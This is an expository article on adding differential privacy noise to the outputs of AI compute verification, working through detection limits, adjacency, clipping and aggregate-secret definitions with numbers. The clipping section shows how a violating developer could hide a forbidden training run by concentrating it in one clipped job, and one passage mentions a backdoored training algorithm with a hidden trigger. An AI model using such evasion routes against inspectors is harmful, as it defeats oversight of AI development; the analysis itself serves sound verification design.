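# Differential privacy noise on AI verification outputs and its cost to soundness

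## What an AI inspection reports and how calibrated noise hides part of it

Differential privacy is a method for releasing statistics about confidential data with a provable limit on how much they reveal. The holder of the data computes the true answer, adds a random number and releases only the sum. A formula sets the typical size of the random number, so the holder can calculate in advance how much a recipient could learn about one person or record. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the definition in 2006, and statistical offices and technology companies have since applied it mostly to data about people.

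AI verification, a younger and less settled subject, concerns how one party can check that another keeps to agreed rules on building and running AI systems, such as a limit on the computing power used in a training run or a ban on deploying a model before it has passed certain safety tests. The checks need evidence that the inspected party badly wants to keep to itself. Adding noise to the results might make inspections easier to accept, but an inspector who receives a noisy answer will miss some violations that the exact answer would have exposed.

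### Who inspects whom

The developer owns the models, data and chips under inspection, and the verifier wants evidence that the developer is complying. Much of the literature calls the developer the "prover". *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, mostly concerns rival states, which would often demonstrate their own compliance while checking each other's. A state may want restraint on all sides but refuse to go first if it cannot see what the others are doing. A national regulator inspecting a company faces a milder form of the same problem.

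*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits the task to large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months. The verifier must establish that the declared uses of those chips comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. In this scheme, a declaration includes training data, code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The verifier cannot simply read these, because they are the developer's most valuable secrets.

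Cankaya describes one way around this in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Devices on the data centre's network cables compute hashes of the passing traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Anyone who later sees the data can check it against the hash, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data from the hash. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the developer keeps the records and can no longer alter them unnoticed. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe the network devices in more detail and expect a demonstration unit to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

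Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the developer must feed the matching records into a sealed checking environment inside its own facility. The environment contains at least three small computing clusters, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster reassembles the records, confirms that they match the hashes, reruns the computation to see whether it produces the recorded output, and checks whether the workload followed the rules, for instance whether the model was on the approved list. A result leaves the environment only if the clusters agree on it, and optical splitters on the outgoing cable let both sides see everything that leaves.

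Nobody has built the whole system, but sealed checking exists on a small scale. An article in Lawfare describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which both sides could inspect the code before it ran.

By default, Cankaya's environment discloses very little, perhaps only the hashes it checked or, if something is wrong, the hashes of the suspicious data. Suppose instead that it returns only the number of sampled records that failed a check. This count is a verification statistic, a number computed from confidential evidence. Comparing it with a threshold gives a verdict of pass or alarm.

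Two probabilities describe how good the verdict is. The detection probability is the chance that a given violation triggers an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the chance that a compliant developer triggers one. Cryptographers call an inspection sound when the detection probability is high and complete when the false alarm rate is low. False alarms are a practical worry because a stray bit flip or a misclassification by the screening software can make a compliant record fail.

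Suppose the verifier samples 300 records and raises an alarm at the first failure. If a fraction p of all records would fail, the chance of at least one failure in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)^n, a formula Cankaya uses to size the inspections. With 1% of records in violation, the detection probability is 95%. But a compliant developer with imperfect equipment can also trigger the alarm. If one record in a thousand fails for technical reasons, the false alarm rate is 26%, which is too high for a treaty to last long. Raising the threshold to two failures cuts the false alarm rate to 3.7% but lowers the detection probability to 80%. These figures assume exact counts, with no noise added.

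### How a correct answer can give a secret away

The sealed environment is meant to make the answer correct and keep anything else from getting out, but it does not protect against what the answer itself reveals. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, treat these as separate problems, which they call input privacy and output privacy.

Suppose the developer runs some workloads in an experimental number format, and these are the ones that fail when the clusters rerun them. The verifier asks how many of 300 records failed the rerun and receives the answer 3. It then asks again, leaving out one record that it knows from other intelligence belongs to the defence ministry, and receives 2. Both answers are correct and no equipment has malfunctioned, but the verifier has learned by subtraction that the ministry's workload failed. If it has guessed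 the cause of the failures, it also knows that the ministry uses the experimental format.

Even a single test can reveal sensitive information. Harack and colleagues describe a verifier testing whether a model recognises a particular camouflage pattern for military hardware. An honest "no" points to a possible weakness in the developer's armed forces. They also consider a test for whether the training code uses a certain algorithm. A suite of such tests could reveal much about how the developer trains its models. The developer could read each test beforehand and refuse those that would reveal too much, but the verifier has a good reason to keep its tests hidden, because a developer who knows them can prepare code that passes.

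Baker and colleagues suggest that a bare pass or fail should reassure the developer, because it leaves the verifier little bandwidth for extracting secrets. That bandwidth is too small to steal a model through the inspection channel in any reasonable time, but the limit doesn't protect the answer to the camouflage question, which fits in one bit. Cankaya warns that even a leak of fewer than ten bits from the checking environment could be consequential, because the verifier's own programmable machines process model weights and customer data there.

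### The definition

Differential privacy compares two possible states of the evidence, called neighbouring inputs. For the running example, take two sets of 300 records that are identical except for one record, which passes its check in one set and fails it in the other. The parties choose what counts as neighbouring, and with it which secret the noise protects; here it is the content of one record. An algorithm M that turns the evidence into a randomised answer satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring inputs x and x′ and every set O of possible answers,

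Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ O] + δ

Anything the verifier might see has a similar probability under either state of the evidence. *Post-processing of Differentially Private Data* (2022) gives the version for personal data, in which every event has a similar probability whether or not a given individual's data was included.

Epsilon defines "much more" through the factor e^ε, which is about 2.72 at ε = 1 and about 1.11 at ε = 0.1. If δ is zero, an exact count fails the test for every ε. The answer "3" has probability one when the evidence contains three failures and probability zero when it contains two, and multiplying zero by any finite factor still gives zero.

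By Bayes' rule, an answer multiplies the verifier's odds that a record failed by the ratio of the answer's probability if the record failed to its probability if it didn't. If the verifier knows the other 299 records and gives the last one a 50% chance of having failed, then with δ = 0, one answer can raise its confidence that the record failed to at most 52.5% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1, and 99.3% at ε = 5. The last of these is hardly any protection, so calling an output "differentially private" means little without giving ε. The limit holds regardless of the verifier's prior knowledge or computing power.

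δ is a small allowance for exceeding the limit. An algorithm that published all the evidence once in a million runs, and nothing otherwise, would satisfy the definition with δ equal to one in a million, so people who use δ keep it tiny.

### Sensitivity, Laplace noise and Gaussian noise

How much noise a statistic needs depends on its sensitivity, the most it can change between neighbouring inputs. Changing one record changes the count of failed checks by at most 1, so the count's sensitivity is 1, whether the sample holds 300 records or 300,000. But if a single workload can use up to 10,000 chip-hours, swapping one workload for another can change the total computing time by almost that much, and the noise has to be large enough to hide that change.

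The standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution. Its density is highest at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, in proportion to exp(−|z|/b) for a noise value z. The scale b is the sensitivity divided by ε. If the true count changes from 3 to 2, its distance from any released value y changes by at most 1, so the density at y changes by a factor of at most exp(1/b), which is e^ε when the sensitivity is 1. Because this bound holds for every y, it also holds for every set of answers, and the method satisfies the definition with δ = 0.

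Now take one release. The true count is 3, the sensitivity is 1 and ε is 1, so the scale is 1. The chance that Laplace noise exceeds t in either direction is exp(−εt/sensitivity), a bound that *Private Learning and Sanitization* (2014) states for the general case. The noisy answer therefore falls

- between 2 and 4 with probability 63%,
- between 1 and 5 with probability 86%,
- between 0 and 6 with probability 95%.

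About one release in forty is negative, which looks odd for a count but is harmless. The variance of the noise is twice the square of its scale, as *Differentially Private Identity and Closeness Testing of Discrete Distributions* (2017) notes, so the standard deviation here is about 1.4.

With this noise, the released value exceeds 3.5 with probability 30% if the true count is 3 and 11% if it is 2. The first probability is e times the second, the largest ratio the privacy guarantee permits at ε = 1. The subtraction trick also becomes much less effective, because the difference between two noisy answers has a standard deviation of 2, while the verifier is trying to tell a true difference of 1 from a true difference of 0. The verifier can still repeat the questions, and each additional answer about the same records adds to the privacy loss.

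The choice of ε matters a great deal for a count as small as 3. At ε = 3, the 95% range narrows to between 2 and 4. At ε = 0.1, it stretches from −27 to 33, and the result is useless to the verifier. If the true count were 60, noise at ε = 1 would barely matter, because the noise has the same absolute size whatever the count.

Gaussian noise, drawn from a bell curve, is the main alternative to Laplace noise. Its privacy parameter, mu, is the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The bell curve thins out faster than the Laplace curve, so the ratio between the densities for a true count of 3 and a true count of 2 grows without limit far from the centre. No epsilon can bound that ratio everywhere, so Gaussian noise always needs a positive delta. For a single count, reaching ε = 1 with δ at one in a million takes a standard deviation of about 4.2, three times that of the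 Laplace noise. The 95% range around a count of 3 then runs from roughly −5 to 11. Gaussian noise is more attractive for long series of releases, because its privacy losses accumulate more slowly.

Once the noisy answer is released, no later processing can weaken the privacy guarantee, which limits what the answer reveals about any one record. The verifier may round 3.7 to 4, replace a negative answer with zero, compare the answer with satellite images, or store it for thirty years and then analyze it with better computers. *Post-processing of Differentially Private Data* gives the one condition, that the processing must not use the confidential data again. Computing another answer from the evidence is a new release with its own privacy loss.

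*How to Use Heuristics for Differential Privacy* (2018) points out that the rule extends to decisions, so any decision based on a differentially private output is itself differentially private. The parties can therefore derive a verdict from the noisy count without further privacy loss. But the verifier can't remove the noise by calculation, and it needs more evidence to recover the lost precision.

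### Where the idea stands

Nearly all practical experience with differential privacy comes from personal records. In its guidelines on evaluating differential privacy guarantees, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes it as a technology that quantifies the risk to individuals whose information appears in a dataset. NIST names the US Census Bureau and large technology corporations as users.

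The closest precedent for adding noise to the result of a check comes from official statistics. *Providing Access to Confidential Research Data Through Synthesis and Verification* (2017) deals with records of US federal employees. Outside researchers work with synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the real ones, and a "verification server" gives them feedback on how well their findings hold for the confidential originals. A snooper with well-chosen queries could use this feedback to estimate confidential values, and one remedy in the paper is to make the feedback differentially private. The parallel with an AI inspection is limited because the developer may be counting on the noise to conceal a violation, while a researcher using the server just loses some precision.

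*Privacy-Preserving Model and Preprocessing Verification for Machine Learning* (Li, Halimi and colleagues, 2025) uses differential privacy to check a model, but adds the noise to the check's input instead of its output. A researcher who has trained a model on sensitive records gives the verifier a noisy copy of those records. The verifier trains a second model on the copy and compares how the two models arrive at their predictions, to see whether the researcher prepared the data properly. The accuracy of the check varied with the dataset and the noise level. In the running example, the clusters check exact records and add noise only to the count they send out, so the noise doesn't reduce the accuracy of the check itself.

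Training a model with differential privacy is different from adding noise to verification outputs. The trainer limits the influence of each example on each training step and adds noise to the step, so that the finished model reveals little about any person in the training data. Users have to trust that the trainer did this, and a separate line of research tries to prove it to them. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), the noise usually makes the model less useful, and a profit-driven trainer has a motive to weaken it or apply it to only some of the steps. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) shows that testing the finished model from outside cannot verify any differential privacy guarantee, using the example of a training algorithm with a hidden trigger that makes it output the training data. In that research, the noise is the thing under inspection.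 Both uses of noise could occur in one data centre, since an inspection could count the training steps that lacked the required noise, and the parties could release that count exactly or with noise of its own.

As of December 2026, no published design for verifying AI agreements appears to prescribe differential privacy noise on its outputs. Cankaya's design relies on small disclosures in a format both sides agree on beforehand. Adding noise would require changing that design, because its three clusters release a result only when their outputs are identical, and the outputs would not match if each cluster added its own random number. The clusters would need a common random draw that neither side could bias.

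Tlaie and Farrell suggest the idea in general terms. Writing about outside evaluation of general-purpose AI models, they list differential privacy among the safeguards twice, once for performance metrics and bias reports and once for statistics on how often evaluators accessed certain data. Each suggestion takes a few sentences and gives no value for ε or estimate of how the noise would affect the evaluators' ability to find a problem. Differential privacy only limits how much an eavesdropper can infer about the difference between neighbouring inputs, so they overstate its protection when they write that it ensures an eavesdropper cannot extract sensitive insights from the results. They also write that the noise masks "individual-level details". In a census, the individual is a person, but a data centre has no such obvious unit, and noise that hides one record among 300 does far less to protect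 a customer who sent half of them.

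## Which secrets the noise protects

All the records in an AI inspection belong to the same developer, so the data alone doesn't determine what the noise should hide. A value of ε has no meaning until the parties decide which inputs are neighbours, meaning inputs that the noise should make hard to tell apart.

Suppose a count of 3 failures among 300 records is released with Laplace noise of scale 1. ε is 1 if neighbouring inputs differ in one record, but 150 if they can differ in all the records of a customer who sent 150. Customers therefore learn little from a promise of "ε = 1" unless the developer says whether it covers a single record or all of a customer's records.

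The parties cannot hide everything about the developer and still give the verifier a useful answer, so they have to pick something smaller to hide. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the neighbouring input as a counterfactual copy of the data without the secret, which serves as a risk-free baseline. When one firm owns all the records, the copy without that firm's secrets is empty, and a verifier learns nothing useful from an answer that looks the same as one computed from an empty database. *Pufferfish* (Kifer and Machanavajjhala) makes the general point that a privacy guarantee free of all assumptions offers little more than releasing nothing.

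### Removing a record or replacing it

What the noise hides also depends on how neighbouring inputs are defined. Under add/remove adjacency, one input contains a record that the other lacks, and the noise hides whether that record is present. Under substitution adjacency, the inputs differ in the contents of one record, and the noise hides those contents. The 300-record example uses substitution because the verifier chose the number of records and already knows it.

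Most software for training models with differential privacy calculates ε under add/remove adjacency. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) shows that this figure overstates how well the noise protects a record's contents. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so in general a guarantee of ε under add/remove gives only 2ε under substitution, and δ grows by a factor of 1 + e^ε. With δ = 0 and an add/remove ε of 1, an observer who starts at 50% confidence can become up to 73% confident that a record was present, and up to 88% confident about which of two versions it was.

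To check that the gap between the add/remove and substitution limits is real, researchers fine-tuned an image classifier 2,500 times, half the time with a target record and half with a replacement built to pull the model the opposite way. An attacker then tried to tell the two groups apart. The measured leakage exceeded the add/remove limit and was consistent with the substitution limit. The attack was weaker in other settings, and leakage stayed under the add/remove limit when the researchers trained a model from scratch and the attacker could alter only the input data. The add/remove limit is therefore not a safe bound on what leaks about a record's contents, although many models will leak less.

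A failure count needs the same noise whether the privacy guarantee covers removing a record or substituting another for it. Each record contributes zero or one, so removing a failure and replacing it with a pass both lower the count by 1. For a breakdown by type of workload, substitution requires twice as much Laplace noise as removal. Removing a training job changes one entry by 1, while replacing it with a customer-service job lowers one entry and raises another, for a combined change of 2. Substitution is probably the right choice for most inspections, because a developer whose data centre is visibly running will care more about hiding what a job did than about hiding that it existed.

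### From one document to a whole training run

Suppose an inspection covers 300 workloads and samples one record from each. It reports the number of failed records and the workloads' total chip-hours. A workload can count for at most 10,000 chip-hours, and a customer can own at most 150 workloads. A large training run that the developer splits into many jobs can make up all 300 workloads.

| Unit of protection | Hidden | Still visible | Sensitivity of failure count | Sensitivity of compute total (chip-hours) |
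|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training record | Whether the training data included one document | The data mix, the model and the amount of computing | 1, if only one sampled record can contain the document | Less than 0.01 per pass over the data |
| One workload | The result and length of one job | Anything that many jobs share | 1 | 10,000 |
| One customer | Everything one customer ran | The size of the business and what its customers have in common | 150 | 1.5 million |
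| One hyperparameter | One setting of a training run | Whatever doesn't depend on that setting | 0 to 300 | 0 to 3 million |
| One training run | The run, including its existence | In practice nothing | 300 | 3 million |

Hiding a single document takes very little noise. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so one pass over a 1,000-token document with a trillion-parameter model takes a fast chip about 15 seconds. Swapping the document also changes the weights that later jobs start from, but those jobs still match their own reruns. The failure count changes only if the check screens the data itself, for example for banned material. This protection matters to the person or publisher behind the document but does almost nothing for the developer's trade secrets.

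Noise scaled to one workload hides whether the defence ministry's workload failed its rerun, but not a cause of failure that many workloads share. If 60 of the 300 workloads fail because they use an experimental number format, the noisy count at ε = 1 falls within 3 of 60 with 95% probability. The verifier learns that about a fifth of the developer's workloads have something unusual in common.

Hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes for a training run, such as the learning rate or the number of steps, don't fit the scheme well. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020), in *Attribute Privacy*, describe a dataset as a table. Differential privacy protects the rows, but an owner may want to protect a column. Bai and colleagues define a version for single cells, in which neighbouring inputs differ in one attribute of one record. That would hide the number format of one job, but a run's settings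 recur in all its jobs. The sensitivity then has to be calculated separately for each setting. Changing the learning rate may leave the chip-hours unchanged, doubling the number of steps roughly doubles them, and changing the number format could turn every pass into a failure.

Hiding a whole training run at ε = 1 requires adding noise of scale 300 to a count that can't exceed 300. The problem is worse if the rule under inspection limits training runs, because noise that hides any single run also hides the violation.

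### Clipping a compute total

The failure count has a built-in sensitivity limit because no record can fail more than once. The only limit on a compute total's sensitivity is the physical capacity of the entire data centre, because a job can use any number of chips for any length of time. Kifer and Machanavajjhala discuss the same problem with a sum of incomes. If incomes have no upper bound, the noise would need infinite variance, which is impossible, and even a bound of a million requires noise on the scale of a million.

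The limit of 10,000 chip-hours in the table is therefore artificial. The usual way to impose such a limit is clipping. The checking environment replaces each contribution above a cap C with C before summing, so the sensitivity of the total is C. Training with differential privacy limits the influence of each example in the same way, as Pradhan and colleagues describe.

Clipping can conceal what the verifier is looking for. Suppose 299 ordinary workloads average 2,000 chip-hours each, and one more is a forbidden training run of 2 million chip-hours. The true total is 2,598,000. Clipping each workload at 10,000 chip-hours reduces the forbidden run to 10,000 and the total to 608,000. At ε = 1, the released figure will be within 30,000 of that with 95% probability. If the agreement allows a million chip-hours in total, the developer passes comfortably. Repeating the inspection many times would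 average out the noise but wouldn't help, because clipping lowers the total every time. If the developer had split the run into 200 jobs of 10,000 chip-hours, all 2 million would have counted, so a violator benefits from putting everything into one job.

Raising the cap to 2 million would let the run be counted in full but make the noise 200 times larger. The parties could instead agree that the noise protects only workloads below the cap, and have the environment check for larger ones without adding noise. Developers may object, since their biggest jobs are often the ones they most want to hide.

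Kifer and Machanavajjhala avoid the cap by protecting less. They require only that it be hard for an observer to tell whether an income lies within k of some value or in the next interval of the same width. Adding Laplace noise of scale 4k/ε to the sum achieves this with no upper bound on incomes, provided they are statistically independent. If the same method is applied to job sizes, with k at 1,000 chip-hours and ε at 1, the noise scale is 4,000 chip-hours, which hides the exact size of every job but leaves the forbidden run easy to detect.

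### Group privacy

Noise scaled to one record gives some protection to a pair of records, less to ten, and hardly any to a hundred. In *Broadening the scope of Differential Privacy using metrics*, Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues treat the possible inputs as points on a graph, with an edge between any two that differ in one record. Two inputs that differ in k records are then k steps apart. Each step can change the probability of an answer by a factor of at most e^ε, so k steps can change it by a factor of at most e^(kε). This weaker guarantee is called group privacy.

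Suppose the count has ε = 0.1 for one workload. An observer who starts at even odds on whether that workload passed can then reach at most 52.5% confidence. For whether a block of 10 workloads all passed or all failed, ε is 1 and the limit rises to 73%. For 50 workloads it is 99.3%, and for a customer with 150 it is so close to 100% that the noise offers almost no protection. To give that customer ε = 0.1, the developer would have to make the noise 150 times larger.

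The allowance δ grows faster. For k records, the general formula multiplies it by 1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε). If ε is 1 and δ starts at one in a million, δ reaches 1.3% for a group of 10. For a group of 15 it exceeds one, so the formula guarantees nothing. The formula must hold for every algorithm, and Gaussian noise does better than it suggests because mu grows only in proportion to k.

A developer who wants to protect only one unit still has to consider groups, because records can be related. In Bai and colleagues' example of an infectious disease, removing one patient's record doesn't protect that patient if infected relatives are still in the data. The same problem arises with workloads that share software. If a buggy library makes the ministry's jobs fail together, an observer can infer a hidden job from the others. The parties could treat all related records as one group, but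 Bai and colleagues note that if all records are loosely related, the group is the entire database.

### Facts about the whole firm

Some of the developer's most valuable secrets, such as its total compute or the architecture of its models, are not in any single record. With a true total of about 600,000 chip-hours and noise scaled to a 10,000 cap at ε = 1, the released total is within 5% of the truth in 95% of cases. The verifier therefore learns roughly how much computing the developer does, which differential privacy is designed to allow. Zhang and colleagues write that it does not aim to protect population-level information, and that results can leak trade secrets even when the owner applies it. An architecture could be revealed in a similar way. If most workloads use the same design, their average chip-hours per billion tokens may be enough to identify it, and averaging over hundreds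 of workloads leaves very little noise.

Firm-wide figures can also reveal a secret about one unit. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues recall an example about the American radio host Terry Gross. Someone who knows that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman learns her height from a noisy average of Lithuanian women's heights, whether or not she is in the data. Likewise, a verifier whose intelligence service reports that the ministry accounts for a tenth of the developer's computing can estimate the ministry's amount from the noisy total.

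### Definitions for aggregate secrets

Kifer and Machanavajjhala designed Pufferfish privacy so that the parties can name the secret directly. Their business example is a shipping company that wants to publish data from its vehicles without revealing how many it owns. The framework needs a list of potential secrets, a list of pairs of secrets that an observer must not be able to tell apart, and a set of probability distributions describing how the data might have arisen. Each distribution θ stands for the beliefs of one possible observer. An algorithm M satisfies the definition if, for every such pair s and s′, every θ that gives both a positive probability, and every output ω,

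Pr[M(Data) = ω | s, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(Data) = ω | s′, θ]

and the same holds with s and s′ exchanged. The output can change the observer's odds between the two secrets by a factor of at most e^ε. The pairs allow fine distinctions. A hospital can hide which disease a patient has while revealing that the patient is ill, and a developer could hide which number format it uses while admitting that it is a non-standard one. *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) presents ordinary differential privacy as the special case in which the pairs are neighbouring databases and the data can have any distribution.

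The guarantee depends on the chosen set of distributions. If the set is too small, the guarantee fails against an observer whose beliefs fall outside it, and if it contains every distribution, the answers become useless. The guarantee can also fail when an algorithm is run more than once. Bai and colleagues construct an algorithm that prints the real dataset beside a decoy, always putting the one where the secret is true on the left and the one where it is false on the right. An observer with the assumed beliefs learns nothing about the secret from one printout, so the measured leakage is zero. But a second run draws a new decoy, so the observer can identify the real dataset as the one that appears twice and learn the secret from its position. They call their examples pathological, but a definition that permits this is dangerous for monthly inspections. They prove that privacy losses add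 up in the ordinary way only if the algorithm also meets inequalities like those of differential privacy. They propose using differentially private noise and recalculating ε to account for relationships in the data.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala left general aggregate secrets to future work, and Zhang and colleagues addressed them with attribute privacy, a form of Pufferfish. One version protects a property of the dataset at hand, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have a disease. Another protects a property of the process that generated the data, such as a drug's underlying success rate. Sensitivity becomes the largest change in the *expected* statistic when the secret changes value. If the statistic doesn't depend on the secret, it needs no noise.

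Suppose the secret is whether 10% or 30% of the 300 workloads use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the model for each input. If these workloads average 1,000 chip-hours and the others 2,000, the expected total is 570,000 chip-hours at 10% and 510,000 at 30%, so the sensitivity is 60,000. With ε = 1 and δ at one in a million, the formula of Zhang and colleagues gives Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of almost 320,000 chip-hours, minus a small deduction for the natural variation between workloads. That is more than half the expected total, even though the secret is only the share of workloads that use the design, not the full design.

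The method assumes that records are independent draws from a distribution and, in its simplest form, that the statistic follows a bell curve. A more general method works for any distribution but usually takes too much computation. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) generalises the version that protects the underlying process, and requires distributions only for the sensitive properties. For an inspection, the assumption of independent draws is the hardest to accept, because a developer chooses its workloads deliberately and knows far more about them than the verifier does. The sensitivity is the maximum over all the distributions considered, so a developer that wants more noise has a reason to argue for including strange ones.

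PAC privacy also starts from a distribution, but it limits an adversary's chance of reconstructing the data. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) defines it through a game in which someone draws the data from a known distribution D and gives the adversary the output. The adversary wins by reconstructing the data closely enough to meet an agreed criterion. The output is private if no adversary can win with probability 1 − δ or more, where δ is the adversary's chance of failure and is unrelated to the δ of differential privacy. To set the noise, the data holder runs the computation many times on simulated data and measures how much the output varies. The data holder need not derive a worst-case sensitivity, so a compute total needs no clipping, and the noise is often much smaller. *PAC to the Future* (Repetto, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) adds cryptographic proofs that the data holder computed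 and applied this noise correctly.

The amount of noise then depends on D. If all 300 workloads are uncertain under D, their total reveals little about any one of them, and the analysis may call for almost no noise. But a verifier who already knows 299 of them can subtract those from the total to find the last. Differential privacy protects against that verifier automatically, while PAC privacy does so only if the parties accounted for such a verifier when they chose D. Xiao and Devadas state that PAC privacy does not in general imply differential privacy. It is also unclear what D should be for an architecture, which is a single fact about one firm and not a sample from a distribution.

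Metric differential privacy needs no distribution. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues replace the list of neighbours with a distance d between possible secrets. Between secrets x and x′, the probability of any set of answers may change by a factor of at most e^(ε·d(x, x′)), so the closer two secrets are, the harder they are to tell apart. In their example, a person may not mind revealing that she is in Paris rather than New York, but wants to hide where in Paris she is. They also apply the idea to smart electricity meters, which are fairly similar to compute meters. *A Decade of Metric Differential Privacy* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the definition keeps two useful properties of the original, namely that later processing can't weaken it and that privacy losses from successive releases add up predictably.

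This seems the best match of the four for a compute total. Suppose the secret is the developer's total, and a difference of 50,000 chip-hours counts as a distance of 1. Laplace noise of scale 50,000 then gives ε = 1. Totals of 600,000 and 650,000 chip-hours are hard to tell apart, so the developer's exact capacity stays secret. The forbidden run of 2 million chip-hours moves the total by a distance of 40, which is too large for the noise to hide, so the verifier can still detect a gross violation.

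The weakness of this definition is that it depends on a choice of distance. *Differentially Private GraphRAG* (2026), which applies the definition to text, notes that ε means nothing without the metric and its scale. Measuring the same total in single chip-hours, for example, would turn ε = 1 into ε = 0.00002 without changing the noise. *Matching Under Metric Privacy* (2026) adds that the choice of metric determines which information is protected. Chip-hours have an obvious scale, but for architectures the parties would have to decide how far a mixture-of-experts model is from one that uses all its parameters for every input, and there is no natural answer.

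## How hiding a difference limits the detection of a violation

Privacy research treats the recipient of a noisy answer as an attacker who tries to work out which of two neighbouring inputs produced it. A verifier does much the same when it tries to tell a compliant developer from a violator. If compliance and the violation are neighbouring inputs, the noise hinders the verifier just as it would an attacker. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) notes that someone running a statistical test normally wants few errors, while privacy requires the adversary to make many.

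How much detection the verifier loses follows from the definition of differential privacy in a few lines, whatever the shape of the noise.

### A violation of one unit

Suppose all 300 sampled records pass their checks in the compliant state x. In the violating state x′, one of them fails because the workload used a banned model. The two states differ in one record, so they are neighbours. The verifier chooses a set A of released values that will trigger an alarm, for instance everything above 3.9. The false alarm rate α is then Pr[M(x) ∈ A], and the detection probability D is Pr[M(x′) ∈ A]. Applied to A, the definition of differential privacy gives

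D ≤ e^ε × α + δ

The definition also applies to the values outside A, which let the developer pass. A compliant developer passes with probability 1 − α and a violator with probability 1 − D, so 1 − α ≤ e^ε × (1 − D) + δ. Solving for D gives

D ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − α − δ)

Detection has to stay below both limits. When false alarms are rare and ε is small, the first formula gives the lower figure.

Wasserman and Zhou (2008), in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, proved the first limit for δ = 0. They imagined two people who each believe that one of them is in a database, and showed that if ε is small, no test on the released data can tell which one it is much better than guessing. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved both limits for any δ. They also proved the converse, that an algorithm is differentially private if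 it satisfies both limits for all neighbours and all possible alarm sets. *Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) derives the limits in the same few steps as above.

The converse means that better engineering can't remove the loss of detection in inspections. Any noise that let the verifier exceed the limits on detection would not provide the promised privacy.

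The table gives the highest possible detection probability for a one-unit violation when δ is zero. A δ of one in a million would not visibly change any entry.

| ε | 0.1% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 7.4% | 36.9% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 20.1% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 99.3% | 99.4% |

With ε = 1 and 1% false alarms, the verifier catches at most 2.7% of one-record violations. An alarm that went off at random in 1% of inspections would catch 1%. Ordinary Laplace noise of scale 1 reaches the 2.7% limit if the alarm goes off when the noisy count exceeds 3.9. When the true count is 0, the noise must exceed 3.9 to set off the alarm, which happens with probability 1%. When the true count is 1, it only has to exceed 2.9, which happens with probability 2.7%.

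For a verifier to have false alarm and miss rates of 1% each, e^ε × 0.01 must be at least 0.99, so ε must be at least ln 99, or about 4.6. At that level, the noise gives a single record almost no protection, because an observer who starts at even odds on whether the record failed can become 99% sure.

Detection would be even less likely under a treaty that allowed no false alarms. With α at zero, the first limit becomes D ≤ δ, so the verifier would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of catching a one-unit violation in each inspection.

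A low detection probability might still deter cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft by Cankaya, assumes a developer that cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. Such a developer holds back when the detection probability times the penalty for getting caught exceeds the gain from cheating. At 2.7% detection, the penalty would have to be 37 times the gain. That figure is too low, because the developer faces a 1% chance of an alarm even when it complies. Cheating raises the chance of an alarm by only 1.7 percentage points, so if every alarm brings the same penalty, the penalty must be about 58 times the gain.

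### Violations of several units

Now suppose the banned model handled k of the 300 records. Switching those records from pass to fail one at a time produces a chain of states in which each is a neighbour of the next. Write D(j) for the probability of an alarm when j records fail, so that D(0) is the false alarm rate. With δ = 0, each step along the chain must satisfy

D(j+1) ≤ the smaller of e^ε × D(j) and 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − D(j))

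*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) shows that applying the one-unit limit k times in this way gives a bound that in general cannot be improved. The intermediate states need not be realistic, since they only connect the two ends.

With ε = 0.1 and a false alarm rate of 1%, each additional failed record can at first multiply the probability of an alarm by at most 1.105, so after 39 records that probability is at most 49%. Beyond that point, the tighter limit is on the probability of missing the violation, which can fall by at most 9.5% per record and takes about another 39 records to reach 1%. The verifier therefore needs a violation of about 78 failed records to keep both false alarms and missed violations at 1%.

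Laplace noise and the simplest possible alarm rule achieve this. If the verifier sets its threshold midway between the compliant count and the count with k failures, the noise has to cover a distance of k/2 to cause either kind of error. The probability of that is ½ × e^(−kε/2). Setting it equal to 1% gives

k = 2 × ln 50 / ε

which is 78.2 at ε = 0.1 and 7.8 at ε = 1. When the two error rates differ, the corresponding formula is k = (ln(1/(2α)) + ln(1/(2β))) / ε, where β is the probability of missing the violation. A verifier at ε = 0.1 that keeps 1% false alarms but accepts 90% detection needs about 55 units, and one that accepts 50% needs 39.

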